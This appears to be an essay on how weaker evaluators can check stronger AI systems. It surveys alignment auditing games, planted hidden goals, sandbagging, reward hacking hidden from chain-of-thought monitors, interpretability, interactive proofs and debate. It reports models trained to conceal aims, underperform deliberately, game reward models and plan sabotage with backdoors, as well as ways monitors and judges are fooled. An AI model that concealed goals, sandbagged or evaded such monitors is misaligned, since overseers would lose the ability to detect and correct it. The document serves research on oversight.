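The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a general version of this difficulty. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by controlling machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. They watch through a camera and reward the system whenever the diamond still seems to be there. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the owners will still reward the system. The system may know that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to extract this "latent" knowledge.

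The owners could add a reporter, a network that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" They would train it on cases where they think they know the answer. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

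| What happened | The camera shows | The owners' label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No theft | The diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Theft | An empty case | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft, with a photograph over the lens | The diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the owners label every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so the results don't show which one they have. If a case like the one in the last row gets into the training data, the owners will mislabel it and penalise the translator.

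The report considers many remedies and looks for a way each could fail. In one, the owners could ask an expert to stage thefts that fool ordinary observers, and label those cases correctly. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the expert. The second reporter would still be wrong about any trick the expert couldn't have thought of.

They could also favour simpler reporters, on the theory that looking up a fact takes less machinery than simulating a person. But if the system represents the vault atom by atom, translating its knowledge into a statement about a diamond might take more machinery than simulating a person.

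Another idea is to attach the reporter to a system that works in a completely different way. A real translator should fail, while a simulator that relies on the camera might do as well as before. However, a simulator could learn to detect when it is attached to a different system and then give bad answers.

The researchers found no remedy that satisfied them, but they were looking for one that would work in the worst case, so their failure doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. It does show what an evaluator would need in order to trust a reporter about the coding agent's patches. She needs to test it on cases where she knows the truth but an observer like her would get it wrong, because both kinds of reporter would pass a test on security holes that she can find herself.

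### Anthropic's blind auditing game

Researchers can create such cases by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported doing this to test whether an alignment audit could uncover an aim that a model had learned to conceal. An alignment audit is an open-ended investigation of a model for unwanted aims or behaviour.

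The researchers planted the aim of getting high scores from the reward model, a separate AI model that scores answers during training, by exploiting its known mistakes. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the trained model would then add chocolate even when it spoiled the dish. The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents describing many such mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. According to Hubinger, who worked on the experiment, the model began to exploit the others too. It had therefore learned something more general than the particular behaviors that were rewarded. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal the aim.

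Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), conversations designed to expose the aim, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim.

The result is encouraging because people found the model's aim even though the model had been concealing it. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show which of them made the difference. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the data. The made-up documents described the mistakes that the model was exploiting, so a team that found those documents had little left to work out. If a model picked up an unwanted aim by accident, its training data might contain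 nothing so explicit.

An evaluator may not always need a model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their written descriptions of activations to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents could succeed without seeing its training data.

Investigators did worse in a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team received ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and could not reliably tell these from models that really were weak. SAEs and probes for deliberate failure looked promising, but only when the researchers tried them after the game, when they already knew which models were failing on purpose. Someone with that knowledge can keep adjusting a tool until it identifies the right models, but an evaluator of a new system can't. Taylor and colleagues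 also point out that one team and ten models are too few to estimate how often any method works.

### Auditing tools on many planted behaviours

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for comparing auditing tools and had an AI agent investigate them. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and writing programs that pass tests by memorising the expected answers. They planted each behaviour using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

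The investigator could always chat with a model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages instead of its own | 53.2% |
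| The model continues answers that begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the model in many unusual situations, which a second AI model thinks up, and don't look inside it. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped the investigator find it. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with weaker concealment.

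Looking inside did help with some models. One had learned to criticise proposed regulations on AI. The investigator noticed this in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools lowered the rate by about four percentage points.

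Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. This is the vault problem in practice, since a model that has learned what an honest confession sounds like can produce one without reporting anything about itself.

The SAE results also show how much the outcome depends on the person or agent using the tool. For the models that memorised test answers, the SAE revealed a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and never reached the right explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to come up with the right one. A large part of checking a system in an audit is therefore generating hypotheses,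 and good hypotheses require knowledge of how models go wrong.

AuditBench probably makes the task easier in one way, because narrow training on a single behaviour leaves clear traces inside a model. Unwanted aims that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. The planted behaviours can also be less reliable than they seem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before testing a new auditing method on them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed. The new method worked on all seven, though a method that works 65% of the time would also succeed on all seven about one time in 20.

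A bigger gap in this evidence is that all 56 models had something to find, whereas an evaluator must also recognise a system that has nothing hidden. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read 50 answers from an ordinary model with no planted behaviour. When the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded only 8% of the time that nothing was hidden. It usually reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right about half the time. An audit that reports hidden goals in most systems that have none can still help developers find faults, but a regulator could not use it to decide which systems to approve.

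### Reading the model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. An evaluator can read it without tools or knowledge of neural networks, though she must understand the task well enough to follow. She can also sometimes see a plan before the model carries it out. In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere called monitoring this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. As TNW (2026) recounts, they asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

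It is fragile partly because training can teach a model to leave things out. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any product. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

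- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement, even though the model was hacking more often.

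Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

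Developers sometimes expose a model's reasoning to the reward signal by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an error at Anthropic did this to about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the company didn't notice it for a long time. Nobody has shown that this taught the models to hide anything, but an outsider reading their reasoning could not have known about the risk. So although an evaluator can read a model's reasoning without much expertise, they need a record of its training to judge how far to believe it.

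More capable models may also need to write less down. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is much better than its predecessor at solving problems without written reasoning and at controlling what its reasoning contains. It quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, one of the 40 researchers, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing." An evaluator may not even know that a model has this control. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more of it than any current model, but that the benchmark for it didn't exist when Google released the model.

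### What interpretability researchers now expect

The most ambitious aim of interpretability was to explain a whole network, piece by piece, the way an engineer might explain a machine. An evaluator with such an explanation might be able to predict what the coding agent would do in untested situations. Two of the leading teams have moved away from this aim.

In a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that no current research is likely to produce a highly reliable way of detecting deception in a system more intelligent than people. Tools such as sparse autoencoders make errors and miss some concepts. Failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none, since the deception may take a form nobody thought to look for. A capable system might also learn to disguise its thoughts from the tools. Nanda doesn't think testing behaviour is reliable either,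 but he recommends using both methods because they may fail in different cases.

His team had by then found that SAEs were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that over the previous year the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on them.

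Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring its activations more urgent. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

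Both teams still look inside models, and recent successes explain why. Inspection revealed unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic used it to estimate how often such awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices. Evaluators could not have learned either from the models' answers. But these successes all involved finding a problem. To support the claim that an agent never commits sabotage, an evaluator would need reason to think she had found every problem. A complete explanation of the network would be the most direct way to get that assurance, but the teams best placed to produce one no longer treat it as their main goal.

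A probe that works could also become unreliable if developers trained models to satisfy it. Google got a similar result with written reasoning, where the model wrote less about reward hacking while signs of it in the solutions became more frequent. Hubinger wants to use interpretability to monitor models for misalignment during training, and developers who act on what they find will need to keep some tools out of training so that they can still trust those tools.

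### Would enough understanding to verify also be enough to build?

Suppose an inspection method approved every aligned system and no misaligned one. A developer could use it to build an aligned system by training one model after another until one passed. If one training run in 20 produced an aligned model, this would take about 20 runs, which would be expensive, but the developer wouldn't need to know why some runs succeeded. If only one run in a billion succeeded, the method would work just as well for checking models but would be no help in building an aligned one.

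If the method is imperfect, the evaluator also needs to know how often the builder's training produces aligned models. Suppose the method approves every aligned model and wrongly approves 1% of misaligned ones. If one training run in 20 produces an aligned model, a model that passes has an 84% chance of being aligned. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is 9%. The same inspection result can therefore justify much more confidence in one developer's model than in another's.

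So far, researchers have been better at detecting some problems than at preventing them. Anthropic can often tell when a model has recognised a test without saying so, but Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Likewise, a probe for sabotage doesn't show which training would have produced an honest agent. This counts against the idea that an evaluator must know how to build an aligned system, at least when she is looking for a particular fault.

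The evaluator does need someone with a different skill that builders have, which is training models to be misaligned in known ways. The main way to find out whether an inspection tool works is to try it on models whose hidden aims are already known. Hubinger considers such models essential, because researchers can evaluate alignment in a model whose misalignment they constructed and then try to apply the lessons to models whose alignment they can't yet evaluate. The more capable the system under inspection, the better hidden the planted aims must be, or the test will be too easy. The evaluator could leave this work to others and use the tools they had validated.

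## Can a weak judge check a stronger, untrusted system?

Besides testing a system and looking inside it, an evaluator can question it under rules that make a lie unlikely to succeed, even if the system is far more intelligent than she is. Computer scientists have studied such rules since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs. In such a proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers a weaker verifier's questions and tries to convince her that a claim is true.

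### Catching a liar with coin flips

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The renaming is then a short witness, but nobody knows of a short witness that works for every pair of graphs that are not isomorphic. The verifier can't try every renaming either, because 100 points have about 10^158 of them. She can still check a prover's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic:

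1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which graph she started from.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim. Otherwise she repeats the process with a new coin flip.

If the claim is true, the renamed graph matches only one of the originals, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If the claim is false, the renamed graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. It will guess right k times in a row with probability 2^−k, which means that she catches it with probability

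1 − 2^−k.

After 20 rounds, a cheating prover has less than a one in a million chance of escaping detection. More intelligence wouldn't help it, because nothing in the renamed graph reveals how the coin landed. Similarly, more intelligence wouldn't help a system tell a test from real use if the two looked exactly the same.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that this method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP, and also problems such as confirming that a Sudoku puzzle has no solution. The theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true "yes" but has only a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

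The theorem therefore applies to some universal claims. For example, a prover could convince a verifier that no combination of the 300 switches in Yao's example makes the agent commit sabotage:

1. The verifier turns the agent's formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for each combination that leads to sabotage and 0 for every other combination. The prover claims that its total over all the combinations is 0.
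2. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, which supposedly gives the total for each setting of the first switch. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. She sets the first switch to a random number from a huge range. A real switch can't be set to 5,000,017, but a variable in a polynomial can. The prover must now defend the total for that number.
4. They do the same for each of the other switches. Every variable then has a value, and she calculates the original polynomial herself.

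If the first total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to support it. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so her random number almost certainly leaves the prover with another false total to defend. She then catches the false claim with her calculation at the end. The exchange takes 300 rounds.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an evaluator must always be as intelligent as the system she judges. But the theorem assumes that an honest prover has unlimited computing power. In the example, the prover must compute sums over about 10^90 combinations, and no known method can do this quickly for every formula. A real AI system could be right about its own safety but unable to prove it.

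The verifier must also be able to write the whole claim as a formula, which nobody can yet do for a claim about what users would object to. Theorists sometimes treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. When problems can include questions to an oracle, IP and PSPACE, which are otherwise equal, differ for almost all oracles.

### How much data it takes to check a learned model

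Goldwasser later took up a question much closer to whether an evaluator must be able to build what she checks. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether someone can check a trained model with less data than it would take to train one. A company offers a buyer a model h that sorts inputs into two groups. The buyer can collect some labelled examples and question the company, but she doesn't trust it. Let L(h) be the chance that h mislabels a new example, and L(H) the lowest such chance for any model in a class H. She wants to accept h only if

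L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small margin.

If she knows the class contains a perfect model, she can test h on a random sample and count its mistakes. The sample size depends on ε and on how confident she wants to be. The data needed to learn a model also grows with the VC dimension of the class, d, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Since d can be as large as you like, learning can require arbitrarily many times more data than checking.

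Checking gets harder when no model is perfect. If h is wrong 15% of the time, it may be the best model in the class or a poor one, and the buyer has to rule out a better one. The company can sometimes give her a witness, meaning evidence she can check, that no model in the class does much better. Suppose the models predict that people will repay a loan if their credit score reaches some cut-off. The company points out that 14% of applicants score below 40 and repay, while another 14% score above 60 and don't. A cut-off above 60 gets the first group wrong, and any other cut-off gets the second group wrong. Every cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 14% of applicants, so a model that is wrong for 15% is close to the best. The buyer needs only a small sample to confirm the two percentages.

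Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to a class whose models each combine d cut-offs. Learning such a model takes at least about d examples, but checking one takes only about √d. If d is a million, the buyer needs about a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their guarantee allowed the model's error rate to be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a later result that removes the factor of two. It also reports that the savings are limited, because a check that has to work for every possible source of data needs at least about √d random examples, whatever the class.

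For another class, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that checking takes about as many examples as learning. In their proof, every model mislabels exactly half of the possible inputs, so the best model is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest inputs. The buyer can't identify that model without learning a lot about how common different inputs are, and questioning the company barely reduces the data she needs.

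Checking can also require less access than learning. Researchers believe some functions are impractical to learn from random examples alone, so a learner needs to choose which inputs to ask about. A buyer who has only random examples can have the company find the answers for inputs she chooses. She can detect lies by mixing in inputs whose answers she already knows. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) improved this method so that the number of examples she needs no longer grows with the length of the inputs.

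These theorems support the view that checking is easier than building, but they concern a model's average error rate on examples with known labels. A coding agent that sabotaged one task in a million would still have a very low average error rate. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model exactly as promised would not show that the model is good. For the same reason, proof that a developer followed its alignment procedure would not show that the procedure worked.

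### Two provers who disagree

An evaluator can learn much more from two competing provers than from one, if one of the two is honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how a weak learner can use such provers to choose the better of two models without seeing inside either. One step of the method lets the learner check a sum with far too many terms for it to add up itself.

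Suppose there are about a billion possible inputs, and one prover claims that the two models disagree on 1,000 of them, 600 in the first half of the list and 400 in the second. If the total is false, at least one of those two figures must be false, and the other prover picks out a false one. The first prover then splits that half the same way. After 30 rounds, they are arguing about a single input, which the learner can check.

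With this method, the learner can pick a model whose error rate is at most slightly above the better one's, and it has to look up the correct answer for at most one input. With a single prover, the same accuracy would require looking up the answers for almost all inputs. The provers may have to do an enormous amount of work, though, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard. The method also needs one honest prover, and two copies of the same AI model might both lie or make the same mistake.

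### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using this idea for questions that depend on human judgement. In their method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value. The other, the defender, traces through the function to show that it is correct. The critic objects to a step where the code relies on a library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company has a different version installed. The judge can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

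If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge working in polynomial time can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to read very little of the debate, with the number of bits growing only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Real debaters have limited computing power, which allows a kind of cheating that Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice, a dishonest debater, claims that the product of two 1,000-digit primes is itself prime. She divides the possible divisors into ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Her opponent, Bob, knows she is lying, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its divisors. To win, he has to say which range contains a divisor, and he can't do that without factoring the number. Alice doesn't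 know where the divisors are either. Christiano's point that a reported flaw is easy to confirm doesn't help Bob, because he has no particular flaw to report. The judge can't reject all arguments of this form, since an honest debater might use the same one about a number that really is prime.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
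2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice earns more the larger the errors she correctly identifies, and Bob loses the same amount.

Suppose one of Alice's ten smaller claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, his error will shrink to about one point. She therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it.

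Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. How much more he needs in this proof depends heavily on how many smaller claims she makes at each step. The amount includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is over a billion for ten, so the result is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

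An honest Alice is sure of winning only if she knows the answers to all her smaller claims and her argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability

ρ × ε

of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most of 99 studies support it. If 66 studies do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single mistake would overturn it, and ρ is 50. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong until three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

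In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use the same condition in a simpler debate. Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, or he can pick a claim to challenge. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when most do not, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. If the argument has four levels like this, a full check would cover 99^4 claims, or about 96 million. Bob has about a 1 in 256 (4^4) chance of catching the lie in one debate, so a few hundred debates would probably be enough. Unlike the earlier result, this one holds for each question, not just on average.

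Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. This makes it hard to use debate to verify the claim that a coding agent never commits sabotage. Suppose Alice divides the claim into 99 kinds of situation. One exception would refute it, so ρ is 99, and debate saves no work compared with checking every kind. An honest Alice would need a more robust argument, with enough overlapping evidence to survive a few mistakes.

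### Experiments with weaker judges

In many early experiments, the debaters could read something the judge could not. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) answered questions about a story they hadn't seen. They were right 84% of the time after two people debated the answer, and 74% of the time with help from one adviser who might be arguing for a wrong answer. Dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time. When AI models replaced the human debaters and advisers, accuracy was about the same with debate (78%) as with one adviser (80%), partly because the models quoted less useful evidence from the story.

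In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models did help weaker judges in this kind of experiment, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But those debaters gave the judges missing information by quoting a story the judges couldn't see. An evaluator can usually see a coding agent's patch but has trouble understanding it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from them, and found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judges to answer the questions themselves.

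In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps judges who can see everything. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings, compared with hearing only the proposer, and made no difference in the other two.

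In one of the successful pairings, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic problems by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a weak judge still needs enough skill to test a specific objection, such as an input that makes a program fail.

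*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds as the gap between judge and system grows. The estimates use Elo ratings, which measure skill in chess, and the results of games between overseers and the models they oversee. In the plan it studies, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which would let the better chess player score about 91%, the plan succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. These rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. The backdoor game is the closest of the four to catching a coding agent's sabotage.

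A judge also has to remain reliable while a system is trained to win the judge's approval. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models can easily learn to exploit AI judges of mathematics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic would prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on difficult mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. When the same model was also trained to criticize its own answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

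Debate worked this well only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In earlier runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting objections to at most 150 words stopped this, though it could also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. The researchers could see the problem because they knew the correct answers, but someone evaluating a more capable system may not know them.

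The newest evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single AI adviser, which might defend either statement, made no significant difference. When groups voted after a debate, with some votes counting more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

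Debate clearly helped these people, but guessing would have been right half the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. A regulator deciding whether to approve a dangerous system would need a far more reliable method.

### Checking an answer and checking the system behind it

Passing the coin-flip test shows the verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic, but it doesn't show what the prover's aims are. A system that planned to seize a company's servers could still supply correct proofs for years. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest arguments can do harm, because a debater could use them to reveal information it should keep secret.

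An evaluator might not need to know a system's aims if she could check everything it did. Before installing a patch from the coding agent, a shop could have a second AI system argue against it to a judge. This could catch sabotage whatever the agent's motive, but not all of it. If the agent sabotaged one patch in 1,000 and the judge caught nine out of ten of those, the shop would still install about one sabotaged patch for every 10,000 it received. Checking patches also doesn't prevent harm the agent causes while working, such as deleting a database.

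Debate could also be used to train an honest system. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched an argument that a system trained through debate would be safe to use. The argument assumes that the judge gives accurate rewards, that training finds the strategies the theory predicts, and that obfuscated arguments don't win. Elasky and colleagues tested only part of the first assumption, on problems with known answers. The argument also depends on the system staying honest after training, and a system that can tell when nobody is judging it might not stay honest.

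The most direct approach would be to debate whether the system itself is aligned. The debaters would have to reduce the question to claims that a person could judge, perhaps about the system's internal activity, which people still can't interpret reliably. Also, under the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater is guaranteed to win only if it knows whether its claims are true. An AI system may not know how it would behave with full control of a company's servers, in which case it might be unable to win even if it were aligned.

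## Is it circular to use AI to judge AI?

AI models already do much of the work of checking other AI models. They search models' reasoning for remarks about tests, grade replayed conversations and act as critics in debates. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic also uses its Claude models to help develop the next ones. The models generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess whether new models are aligned. A misaligned Claude model could deliberately undermine this work by planting bugs or designing flawed experiments, which might make the next model less safe.

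An evaluator may believe the coding agent is aligned because an AI judge approved it, but that approval is weak evidence unless the judge is competent and honest. If her only reason for trusting the judge is that another AI system approved it, she has the same problem with that system. Gumbau Mezquita's endless chain of supervisors is a formal version of this worry.

### Accusations and approvals

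An AI judge's criticisms can be useful even if nobody trusts the judge, because a reported flaw is usually easy to confirm, while an approval gives the evaluator nothing specific to check. One researcher who asks language models about scientific work can usually confirm it when a model names a key idea that a paper is missing, but when a model says the paper looks good, he can't confirm that nothing is missing. Models have sometimes flattered him by not mentioning a confusion in his own work.

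Relying on an AI judge's approvals is harmfully circular when the evidence that the judge is honest would look the same if it were dishonest. Two obvious cases are the coding agent grading itself and two copies of one model approving each other's work.

An evaluator can also test a judge on cases where she knows the answer. She could have programmers write 1,000 patches and sabotage 200 of them. If the judge flags 180 of the sabotaged patches and eight of the 800 honest ones, she learns that it misses about 10% of such sabotage and wrongly flags about 1% of honest patches. The test isn't circular, because these figures rest on the programmers' knowledge of which patches they sabotaged. The figures have the usual limits of tests with planted flaws, but she can make the test harder for the judge to recognise by mixing the programmers' patches with the agent's real ones.

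The judge also doesn't have to be aligned in every respect. A model that gives bad medical advice may still be good at detecting weakened tests. The evaluator can therefore use a fairly narrow claim about the judge to support a much broader claim about the agent.

### Using one system to check the next

Leike's plan for alignment research depends on bootstrapping, in which people check a fairly weak system themselves and then use it to help check a stronger one. Once they have accepted the stronger system, they use it to help check its successor, and so on. This isn't circular, because the chain starts with people's own judgement, but it can still fail at any step.

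Each judge must be honest about its successor, even when the successor is a newer version of itself. It must also be able to find the successor's faults, so the successor can't be too much more capable. In Engels's estimates, oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew. The definition of sabotage also has to stay the same. If each judge is slightly more tolerant of weakened tests than the one before, the tenth may approve an agent that the first would have rejected, even though no single change looked wrong.

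Small risks add up over a long chain. If each step has a 95% chance of going well when the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten steps go well is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

This assumes that nobody notices a failure. If people make their own checks at every step and catch half the failures in time to fix them, the figure rises to 0.975^10, or about 78%. These checks matter most after a step has gone wrong, because a misaligned judge may approve another misaligned system.

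A judge that writes training data could also pass its faults to its successor. Treutlein and colleagues came across a possible example when they trained models to sabotage Anthropic. They told one model to commit sabotage, then trained others on its work after removing the instruction and the private reasoning about sabotage. When one of the trained models had to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors. The researchers suggest this may be subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't appear to express it. If so, people could read all the training data without seeing the problem.

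### Judges with the same blind spot

An evaluator who doubts one judge might add a second. If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss a fault only 1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

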